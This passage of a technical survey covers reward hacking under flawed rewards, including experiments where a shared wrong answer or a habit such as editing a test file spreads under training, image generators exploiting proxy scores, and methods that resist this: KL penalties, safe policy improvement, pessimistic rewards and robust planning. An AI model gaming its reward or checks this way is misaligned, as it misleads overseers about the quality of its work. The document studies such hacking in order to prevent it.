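A wrong answer that is accepted on 60% of prompts therefore becomes more common while the pass rate is below 60%, and rarer once it is above 60%. This simple formula predicted the direction of change on individual prompts no better than chance. A version that used the model's measured probabilities and gradients was right 70% of the time. Other effects of sharing were about as large as the one the formula describes.

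The main experiments had no KL penalty. The next table shows the average change in the hack fraction over ten runs, from a starting level of about 13%. Adam and plain gradient descent are two ways of turning gradients into updates.

| Training method | Each prompt accepts a different wrong answer | All prompts accept the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, step size 0.001 | −10 points | +3 points |
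| Adam, step size 0.003 | −10 points | +60 points |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −10 points | +66 points |
| Plain gradient descent | −8 points | +87 points |

The +3 is within its margin of error. With much larger steps, even the separate wrong answers became more common. When each prompt had its own copy of the network, the difference between the two columns disappeared. Sharing parameters can therefore suppress a hack that works on few prompts and amplify one that works on every prompt.

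In both cases, a KL penalty pulls the hack fraction back towards the base policy's level, which can do harm. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each prompt, a penalty with β = 0.3 returned the hack fraction to its starting level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. About two-thirds of that fall came from the returning hacks, and the rest came from answers the checker rejects, which the penalty also preserves. The penalty helps only if the base policy's mixture of hacks and solutions is better than the one training would produce without the penalty.

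Repairing the checker may help more than adjusting β. Li and colleagues trained a base model with both kinds of wrong answer, shared and separate, and compared two repairs that removed equally many of the checker's errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the shared wrong answer and 90.9% when they removed the separate ones. With larger steps, the gap grew to 38 points. The checker's pass rate was at least 97% in every case, so it did not reveal the loss of accuracy.

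These experiments differ greatly from training a large language model. Every answer has two digits, so a shared hack is one identical string, whereas in a large model it might be a general habit, such as editing the test file. The researchers also put the wrong answers into the base model through its earlier training, so the policy never had to discover a hack.

### Variety and forgetting

Many policies can earn a perfect score under a pass-or-fail reward. Always giving the same correct answer scores as well as giving every correct answer in the base policy's proportions, so the reward alone does not encourage variety. Among the policies with perfect scores, a small KL penalty favours the one closest to the base policy, which Dymetman proves is the base policy restricted to accepted answers.

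For a base model that passes 20% of the time, that policy is 1.61 nats away, while always giving a single one-in-a-million correct answer uses 13.8 nats and scores no better. If the base policy passes with probability A, the designer can choose β from a target pass rate p:

$$\frac1\beta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{A}{1-A}.$$

Raising the pass rate from 20% to 95% requires β ≈ 0.23 and uses 1.34 nats.

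But a small β can favour a narrow policy when the network can't represent the ideal one, as with Dymetman's three-token sequences. In another of his examples, with three correct answers, one policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the answers in almost their original proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher on the penalised objective when β is below about 0.064. This could explain why, as he describes, models trained this way are more often right on the first attempt but solve fewer problems when allowed many attempts, sometimes fewer than the base model.

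Staying near the base model also helps preserve skills that the new training doesn't cover. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task. At similar performance on that task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training on examples. Their explanation is that a model learning from its own samples tends to find a solution close to where it started, while supervised training can pull it towards a distant one.

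This may partly explain why recipes without a KL penalty can work. But the solution closest to the base model can still contain hacks. In the programming example above, the closest policy with a perfect score hacks 91% of the time.

### Image generators

The reward for an image is usually a cruder proxy than a check on a maths answer. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two such rewards. One measured whether written words in the image were correct, and the other, GenEval, checked properties such as the number, colour and position of objects. HPSv3, a separate model of human preferences, scored the quality of the results.

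| Training | Text accuracy | Quality after text training | GenEval score | Quality after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

If HPSv3 stands in for the true reward, training without a penalty led to reward hacking on both tasks, and the KL penalty prevented it. Unpenalised models produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. The penalised model gained less proxy reward in the same number of steps, 600 for text and 2,000 for GenEval. The table doesn't show whether the penalised model would have caught up with more training, or whether stopping the unpenalised run early would have worked as well, as Gao and colleagues found for language models.

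GARDO, the researchers' own method, applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. It gives each image a suspicion score, which is the share of the batch the image beats on the proxy reward minus the average share it beats on two other reward models. If the proxy reward is text accuracy, an image that beats 95% of the batch on it but only 20% and 30% on the other two models gets a score of 0.70. GARDO penalises the images with the highest scores, about 10% of the total, with β = 0.04. It also resets the base policy to the current one from time to time, and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

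The combination nearly restored the base model's quality without losing proxy reward, but the results don't support every claim that He and colleagues make for it. On GenEval, its quality score is below the base model's and well below that of the plain KL penalty. Without the extra weight for variety, the score was only 8.61. Their "unseen" measures of quality also include the two models that select suspicious images, although those models influenced the training. Because the base policy moves, nothing limits the total distance from the original model. When text training continued from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose to 0.96 and quality fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

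A counting task shows the downside of the penalty when the proxy is closer to what people want. He and colleagues trained the model to draw one to nine objects and then asked it for ten, which the base model almost never managed.

| Training | One to nine objects | Ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28% | 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% |
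| GARDO | 77% | 38% |

After 2,000 steps, the stronger penalty had prevented most of the learning. The weaker one reduced accuracy on the trained range by 21 points but hardly affected the model's ability to draw ten objects.

In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) compared training methods at equal levels of variety, which is fairer than comparing them after equal numbers of training steps. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator, to raise its score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches its prompt. Stable Diffusion starts from noise and removes it in steps. iADD trains only a few of these steps at first and adds more later. While generating training images, it abandons unpromising ones early and makes several versions of promising ones.

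With a KL penalty, iADD scored 0.380, compared with 0.358 for DPOK, an earlier method that also uses a KL penalty. On prompts that were difficult for the base model, 56% of iADD's images passed a score threshold, compared with 28% of DPOK's. Neupane and colleagues report that the penalty reduced reward hacking but that iADD did better without it. In a separate comparison, iADD without the penalty reached 78% on difficult prompts, although the researchers chose the checkpoints differently.

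These figures provide little evidence about hacking, because they all come from the score that training was optimising. Neupane and colleagues note that for the prompt "chicken playing chess", CLIP may give a high score to an image of cooked chicken next to a chessboard. In their human study, raters preferred iADD's images to those of two other training methods, but none of the three methods used a KL penalty. The study therefore suggests that better training can improve images without a KL penalty, but it does not show how much hacking the penalty prevented.

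### When the base policy is too weak

A good divergence budget can't make up for a poor base policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that a strong divergence penalty then keeps the trained policy poor too, while a weak one lets it exploit the faulty reward. There may be no penalty weight β in between that gives good results.

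The rare-event bound limits good outcomes as well as bad ones, so it quantifies the first half of this argument. With a budget of 1 nat, a base policy that succeeds half the time can improve to 100%, but one that succeeds 1% of the time can reach at most 36%. Raising the budget to 4.6 nats would allow the weaker policy to succeed every time, but it would also allow an optimiser to make any other outcome with a 1% base probability certain, including a hack.

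Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore repair the reward and use the base policy only for comparison. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward, collect preferences between pairs of runs from this policy and the base policy, and fit a correction to the reward. They try to leave the reward unchanged where it ranked a pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, they favour lowering the reward of the worse run, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. They prove that, under noiseless preferences and other ideal conditions, the trained policy is at least as good as the base policy once it stops changing between rounds.

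The experiments covered simulated traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic lockdowns and a small gardening game, but no language or image models. Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the base policy in all four, and also beat policies trained on the original reward with the best of several divergence penalties. The method still matched or outperformed the alternatives when the base policy was random. The results average only three runs, and a program with access to the true reward supplied the preferences. In the insulin task, the policy eventually got worse with more training on the repaired reward, so even a repaired reward may need a limit on how hard the policy optimises it.

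## Improving on a baseline from recorded data

Repairing a reward usually means running new policies and asking people to judge them, but sometimes nobody can run a new policy safely. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome may take years to appear and a bad policy could do harm throughout. The designer has only records of what the current policy did, and wants a new policy that is, with high probability, no worse. The current policy, called the baseline, serves as the base policy. Most methods for this task treat the recorded rewards as correct and deal only with the shortage of data.

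### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Suppose the support assistant's usual answer to a question satisfies 70% of customers, and the log contains 400 uses of it. The log also contains 20 unusual answers with four uses each, and each of these has a true satisfaction rate of 50%. The chance that at least one of the 20 satisfied three or more of its four customers is 99.9%. An optimiser that picks the highest observed rate will therefore choose an unusual answer more than 99% of the time. That answer's observed rate will be at least 75%, although its true rate is 50%.

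More records of the baseline's usual action don't help, because the errors come from actions with few records. Laroche and colleagues saw this in a 25-square grid with four possible actions. Ordinary planning on the recorded data fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even with very large datasets, because the baseline had tried some actions only once or twice.

### Testing a candidate on data held back

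*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) applies a statistical test to the new policy before anyone uses it. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as the baseline's average return, and an error rate δ.

1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and hold back the rest.
2. Search the training set for one candidate policy that is likely to perform well and pass the test.
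3. For each run held back, multiply the return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, by the probability ratio of the whole run under the candidate and the baseline. The average of these weighted returns estimates the candidate's performance without running it.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on that average. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum, and otherwise report that there is no solution.

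The probability of returning a policy below the minimum is then at most δ, provided that the future resembles the past. Holding data back is essential because testing two candidates on the same data and accepting either could raise the error rate to 2δ, and a real search compares far more than two. Repeating the whole procedure also raises the error rate. The paper originally gave 2δ as the upper bound over k rounds, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the probability of an error over ten rounds could be as high as 50%.

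For n runs, the strictest of their bounds cuts each weighted return off at a level c, which can only lower the average, and subtracts two corrections:

$$\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where Ȳ and V are the mean and variance of the cut-off values. In 100,000 simulated trials on data with a heavy upper tail, this bound was never wrong, although the target allowed errors 5% of the time. A bootstrap bound, which resamples the data to estimate the uncertainty, was wrong about 5% of the time. It makes better use of the data but has no strict guarantee.

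Estimates are least reliable for long runs, because the ratios multiply. The variance of the weights is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies over whole runs. If the assistant made the moderate shift described in the first section in each of 20 independent replies, 1,000 recorded conversations would be about as informative as four conversations with the new policy.

### Comparing both policies in the same model

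The test either accepts the whole candidate or rejects it. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, wanted a policy that could improve on the baseline in well-recorded states and follow it elsewhere. They build a set Ξ of environment models that are consistent with the data, and look for the policy with the best guaranteed improvement:

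$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\Xi}\ \big[J_P(\pi)-J_P(\pi_0)\big],$$

where J_P is the expected return in model P. The baseline itself scores zero, so the maximum can't be negative. If the true environment is in the set, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline.

The new policy and the baseline should be compared under the same model. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline returns 10 in one plausible model and −10 in another, while a better policy returns 11 and −9. A test that sets the new policy's worst case (−9) against the baseline's best case (10) rejects the new policy, even though it is better by 1 in both models. The best policy may also have to be random. Suppose one action improves on the baseline by 1 in the first model and matches it in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability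 guarantees an expected improvement of ½.

Petrik and colleagues also bound how far the result can fall short of the optimal policy. With rewards between −R and R, the shortfall is at most 2γR/(1−γ)² times the sum of two averages of the model error, one over the states that the optimal policy visits and one over the states that the baseline visits. The shortfall also never exceeds the baseline's. At γ = 0.95 and R = 1 the factor is 760, so the model has to be very accurate before the bound is useful.

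Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Their approximation assumes that the model makes no errors about the baseline's own actions. It did best in a simulation of website customers when samples were few, and in most cases when trading energy with a battery. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes each action at least some of the time, the assumption removes all uncertainty and reduces the problem to ordinary planning.

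### Copying the baseline where records are few

Laroche and colleagues' own method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), needs only counts and a threshold N.

1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
2. Where an action has fewer than N records, keep the baseline's probability for it.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.
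4. Estimate the values again under the new policy, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

The next table uses the probabilities and values from their worked example, with invented counts for 50 visits to one state and a threshold of 12.

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | Ordinary planning | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
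| B | 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action D looks best, but ten records are too few, so SPIBB leaves its probability at 0.2 and moves B's probability to C. The relaxed version can lower but not raise the probability of an action with few records, so it also drops A. The average estimated value rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 with SPIBB and 3.2 with the relaxed version.

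For SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy's true improvement over the baseline is at least its estimated improvement minus

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}},$$

where V_max is the largest possible return and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. (The paper's main text puts the logarithm outside the root, but the proof has it inside.) In their 25-square grid, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, this correction is about 573/√N. The baseline there scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, so a guaranteed improvement would need more than eight million records of each action. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20. The theorem therefore explains why the method works, but the evidence that it is safe at practical thresholds is experimental.

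The experimental evidence is fairly good. Across 100,000 random datasets for the grid, the relaxed version of SPIBB averaged above the baseline's performance even in its worst 1% of runs. A rival method that lowers the reward of rarely recorded actions had a similar overall average but some catastrophic runs. It worked only when its penalty was close to 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary planning, and at 0.004 it stayed where data were plentiful and ignored the goal. In a simulated helicopter task, a standard deep-learning method produced policies much worse than the baseline, while SPIBB improved the average and, with a threshold of at least 8, the worst 10% of runs. When the baseline was poor, however, ordinary planning was also safe, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets.

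Later versions relax two of its requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) allows small changes to poorly recorded actions, where the original allowed none. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves a guarantee for when the designer has to estimate the baseline from the records, as when the baseline is the behaviour of human staff.

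Like the pessimistic methods in the first section, SPIBB protects against a wrong reward only while the log is small. With a threshold of 100 and a log of 10,000 replies, it leaves the probability of the assistant's gamed answer at 0.001 and assigns the rest to the careful answer, which yields a true reward of 0.989. With a million replies, the gamed answer passes the threshold and SPIBB chooses it every time.

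### Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty

A threshold treats 11 records as useless and 12 as sufficient. Pessimism makes the change gradual, by subtracting from each estimate an allowance that shrinks as records accumulate. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, do this for problems with a fixed number of steps. Working back from the last step, they compute

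$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')-\Gamma_h(s,a)$$

and choose the action with the highest result. Here r̂ and P̂ are the estimated reward and transition probabilities at step h, V̂ is the estimated value of the next state, and Γ is the allowance. With high probability, Γ must be at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action.

For a single decision, the guarantee takes one line. If the method picks action a, then for any other action b,

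$$\text{true}(a)\ \ge\ \text{estimate}(a)-\Gamma(a)\ \ge\ \text{estimate}(b)-\Gamma(b)\ \ge\ \text{true}(b)-2\,\Gamma(b).$$

The loss compared with b depends only on how well the data cover b, not on the other actions the optimiser considered. Over several steps, the loss compared with any policy is at most twice the sum of the allowances along the path that policy would take. If the data cover a good policy well, the learned policy is nearly as good, even if the data cover most other policies badly.

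In the example with 21 answers, a standard 95% allowance (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all the answers at once) is 0.92 for four records and 0.09 for 400. An unusual answer with a perfect record then scores 0.08, and the usual answer scores about 0.61. But an unusual answer with a true satisfaction rate of 95% would need about 30 records before it could be expected to score higher than the usual one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same drawback, that pessimism avoids actions with few records even when their true value is high. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends an allowance that depends on how much the outcomes vary, which reduces the problem because an action with consistent results needs fewer records.

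Counts are of little use when a neural network estimates values for states that never repeat exactly. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changes the training loss instead. While the network fits the recorded rewards, an extra term with weight α lowers its values for actions the new policy favours and raises them for recorded actions. If the network can fit any values, the minimum in each state is

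$$Q(a)=y(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-1\right),$$

where y(a) is the value that ordinary training would give and π₀ is the recorded behaviour. Averaged over the new policy's actions, the reduction is α times the chi-squared divergence, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned values are a lower bound on the policy's real performance.

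At α = 0.1, the penalty takes 0.4 points from a policy that always gives the assistant's careful answer and 100 from one that always games the rating. The penalty measures distance from the recorded behaviour, and at a fixed α it doesn't shrink as the log grows. This can limit how much the policy improves when the recorded behaviour is poor. On two simulated walking and running tasks, conservative Q-learning trained on a mixture of expert and random data did worse as the random share increased.

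### Preferences and the coverage of one policy

A reward model trained on human preferences has the same problem, because its data cover only some of the possible answers. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) ask how many comparisons a method needs when both answers in each comparison come from the base policy. They measure how well the data cover a policy by its coverage C, which, as before, is one plus the policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy.

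For the assistant, C is about 5 for always giving the careful answer and 1,000 for always gaming the rating. A method with a single-policy guarantee can match the careful policy using a number of comparisons proportional to that policy's C, which is about 5. Without the guarantee, the number may depend on the C of the worst-covered policy, which is 1,000. The base policy has C = 1, so a single-policy guarantee also means the result is never much worse than the base policy.

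A KL penalty doesn't give this guarantee, because KL can be small while C is large. Raising a one-in-a-million answer to 1% gives a KL of only 0.08 nats but C = 101. If the reward model overrates that answer by 10 and is right about the rest, its root-mean-square error on the base policy's answers is only 0.01, but it overstates the new policy's average reward by 0.1. A chi-squared penalty limits this kind of error directly, by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound given earlier. The optimal policy also differs between penalties. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty allows probability ratios up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000, while Huang and colleagues' penalty keeps them to around 11, up to a constant factor.

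Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, so that β ln(π/π₀) serves as the reward, and trains the policy to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher reward. χPO replaces ln z, where z = π/π₀, with z + ln z. The added z comes from a chi-squared penalty. χPO keeps the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to zero, where the inversion fails.

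With the right β, and leaving out constants, χPO falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where C^{π*} is the coverage of π*, n the number of comparisons, |Π| the number of policies that the network can represent, R_max the largest reward and V_max a limit on the differences in reward that those policies imply. The right β depends on C, which the designer doesn't know. A β chosen without it makes the required data grow with C² instead of C. The exponential factor is also large. If rewards range up to 3, it multiplies the number of comparisons by about 160,000. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred, and note that earlier analyses contain it too.

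The theorem assumes that people's choices follow this model with the true reward. It therefore covers mistakes caused by too few comparisons, but not those caused by a shared preference for false promises. Huang and colleagues prove that a single-policy guarantee is impossible for preferences that no single reward can describe.

### Does a pessimistic reward make KL unnecessary?

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) make the reward model itself pessimistic. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps. It draws 64 answers to a prompt and picks the one with the highest reward. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that answer's advantage over a reference answer, while still fitting the recorded preferences. An answer keeps a high reward only if the preference data support it. Xu and colleagues conclude that a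 policy can then maximise this reward without a KL penalty.

They tested this on summarising Reddit posts, using a language model of about a billion parameters. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged how often each policy's summary was better than a human-written one.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
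| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, pessimism prevented the collapse that the ordinary reward caused. This is strong evidence that PET removes many exploitable errors. The evidence that dropping the penalty brings any benefit is much weaker, because the best pessimistic policy beat the ordinary KL-penalised one by only 0.6 points. Reliably distinguishing the two rates would take about 100,000 independent judgments of each policy.

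The same paper includes a wider comparison of several of these methods. On film reviews, the score is the probability that a continuation is positive, according to the same language model that produced the preference labels.

| Method | Summaries | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 25.6% | 89.6% |
| Best-of-n, ordinary reward | 32.0% | 90.7% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 40.2% | 91.8% |
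| DPO | 38.8% | 95.0% |
| RPO (DPO plus an imitation term) | 34.0% | 93.5% |
| χPO | 39.2% | 92.8% |
| PET, then PPO without a penalty | 40.8% | 98.3% |

PET has a clear lead on film reviews, but that test measures only positive sentiment, so it can't show whether the reviews became worse in other ways. χPO is slightly ahead of DPO on one task and behind on the other, so its better guarantee doesn't give it a consistent advantage here. Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of χPO, and left out the chi-squared sampling method from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* because they could draw only 64 samples per prompt instead of 8,192. In the judge's direct comparisons with summaries from six other policies, PET's summaries won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

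PET's main claim rests on a policy trained with PPO, but its theorem covers only best-of-n sampling. The theorem guarantees that best-of-n with the pessimistic reward does about as well as best-of-n with any other reward, if the data cover the policy being matched. Best-of-n policies are already strictly limited. With n = 64, they are at most 3.2 nats from the base policy and can make no answer more than 64 times as likely. The PPO policy was 114 nats away, and at that distance the rare-event bound allows a policy to always do something that the base policy does only once in 10⁴⁹ attempts. Its safety therefore depends entirely on the reward model, which PET corrected only against the best of 64 ordinary samples.

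## Planning for a wrong model of the environment

The methods in the last section assume that the records come from the environment in which the new policy will run. This assumption fails for an insulin pump whose policy was trained on simulated patients. If real patients respond differently to insulin, more simulated runs will only fit the policy more closely to the simulator.

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) replaces the single model of the environment with an uncertainty set, which contains every model the designer wants to guard against. Petrik and colleagues used such a set to guarantee an improvement over a baseline. The usual, simpler aim is to find a policy with the highest worst-case return across the set.

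### A game against the environment

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where P stands for the transition probabilities and 𝒫 for the uncertainty set. We can read this as a game. The planner chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary who knows the policy then picks the transition probabilities that hurt it most. The set usually surrounds a nominal model, which is the designer's best single guess, such as the simulator.

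Finding the worst model in the set is NP-hard if the set can have any shape, even for one fixed policy. Ho and colleagues credit this result to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the problem remains NP-hard when the set is convex, and according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the answer is NP-hard.

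The difficulty comes from unknowns that affect more than one state. Suppose 30 features of a patient's body are unknown, each has two possible values, and each affects the transitions in many states. The worst value of one feature can depend on all the others, and there are over a billion combinations. The best policy may also need to remember the patient's early responses, because they reveal how the body will respond later.

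Most work therefore assumes that the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, it also chooses separately for each action. In an s-rectangular set, a joint limit may link its choices for the actions within a state.

Separate choices allow the planner to solve the problem one state at a time, as Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) showed for (s,a)-rectangular sets. Let Q(s,a) be the worst-case return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The robust Bellman equation is

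$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The robust Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in taking a minimum over the possible transition models. The planner starts from any guess of the state values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it to less than a hundredth of its initial size. When this equation holds, some optimal policy is deterministic and needs no memory.

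### One step with a KL ball

A common choice for each 𝒫_{s,a} is a KL ball, the set of all distributions q with KL(q‖p) ≤ κ, where p is the nominal distribution and κ the radius. The minimum in the Bellman equation then runs over as many numbers as there are next states. A dual formula, which Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use in their algorithm, reduces it to a search over one number λ:

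$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\kappa}\mathbb{E}_q[V]=\max_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\kappa\Big\},$$

with V the value of the next state.

The proof uses the inequality behind the reward guarantee for KL penalties, E_q[f] ≤ KL(q‖p) + ln E_p[e^f]. Setting f = −V/λ and multiplying by −λ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V]\ \ge\ -\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p),$$

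and since KL(q‖p) is at most κ, every λ gives a lower bound on the worst case. The bound is exact when q is proportional to p e^{−V/λ} and lies on the edge of the ball. As λ falls, this distribution moves steadily away from p, so some λ puts it exactly on the edge, unless the ball is large enough for the adversary to make the worst next state certain. In that case the bound approaches the lowest value as λ shrinks to zero.

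Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The nominal average is 9. With a radius of 0.1 nats, the best λ is about 8.8. The good state has weight 0.9e^{−10/8.8} = 0.289 and the bad state keeps its weight of 0.1, so the adversary raises the probability of the bad state to 0.1/0.389, or 25.7%. The worst-case average is therefore 7.43, and the formula gives the same value, −8.8 ln 0.389 − 0.88 = 7.43.

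For small radii, Wang and Zhang (2026) use a simpler approximation in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, the nominal mean minus √(2κ) standard deviations. The standard deviation here is 3.

| Radius (nats) | Probability of the bad state | Worst-case value | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.4% | 8.86 | 8.87 |
| 0.01 | 14.5% | 8.55 | 8.58 |
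| 0.1 | 25.7% | 7.43 | 7.66 |
| 1 | 68.9% | 3.11 | 4.76 |
| 2.31 | 100% | 0 | 2.55 |

The approximation is too optimistic in this example, and far too optimistic at large radii. But it lets an algorithm learn from one simulated transition at a time, by keeping running averages of the next value and its square. Wang and Zhang prove that the method converges when γ(1 + √(2κ)) is below 1. That requires a radius below about 0.006 at γ = 0.9 and below about 0.00005 at γ = 0.99, though they report that the method works at much larger radii in many problems.

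### Choosing the set and its radius

A KL ball around a nominal model excludes any model that allows events the nominal model rules out. This is useful when the ball surrounds a trusted policy, but a weakness when it surrounds a simulator. For example, if no simulated patient ever faints, a robust plan does not account for fainting, however large the radius.

Total variation has the opposite fault of allowing implausible transitions. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move ten percentage points of probability from the best next state to the worst state anywhere in the model. In the 10-or-0 example, this lowers the value to 8. If the model also has a state worth −100, the value falls to −2, even if this action can't lead to that state.

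Wasserstein balls are a compromise. They limit the average distance between states that the adversary can move probability, so moving it to a distant glucose level uses more of the budget than moving it to a nearby one. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) train policies against the worst model in such a ball in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*. They note that the usual gradient formula doesn't apply directly, because the worst model changes whenever the policy does. Another option is to cap the probability ratio, which makes the worst case the CVaR of the next value.

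If the nominal model comes from data, the radius can be set statistically. Ho and colleagues mention Hoeffding-style bounds for sets based on the sum of absolute differences. For a KL ball with two possible next states, a standard large-sample approximation puts the true probabilities inside a radius of 1.92/n with 95% confidence, where n is the number of records. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to about 19 records, and a radius of 0.002 to about 1,000. Covering 1,000 state-action pairs at once with the same confidence requires a radius of about 8.2/n.

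These radii cover only sampling error, so they shrink to zero as simulated data accumulate, even if the simulator is wrong. To cover errors in the simulator itself, the designer can decide which real environments the plan must handle and compute their distance from the simulator. If the simulator puts the chance of a bad reaction at 10% and doctors think it could be 20%, the ball needs a radius of at least 0.044 nats. It will then also contain every other model within 0.044 nats, including many that no doctor would believe.

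### Worst cases that cannot all be true

Rectangular sets make planning possible, but they also let the adversary combine errors that cannot occur together. Suppose a patient responds to insulin either strongly or weakly, and each day brings one spell of high glucose and one of low glucose. A patient with a weak response loses 5 points during the high spell, because the dose doesn't work, and one with a strong response loses 5 points during the low spell, because glucose falls too far. Every real patient therefore loses 5 points a day. A rectangular adversary can make the response weak in the high state and strong in the low state, so the planner calculates a worst-case loss of 10 points. It therefore chooses to call a nurse for a loss of 7 points, which is worse for every possible patient.

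Something similar happens when the sets are estimated from data. Independent sampling errors partly cancel over a long run, but the adversary pushes every error to its limit in the harmful direction. A task with ten steps that each succeed with probability 0.9 has a nominal 35% chance of being finished, but the worst-case chance is 5% with a KL radius of 0.1 at each step.

An s-rectangular set can remove the contradictions within a state. The next table gives the value of two doses for each kind of patient.

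| Dose | Strong response | Weak response | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 4 | 4 |
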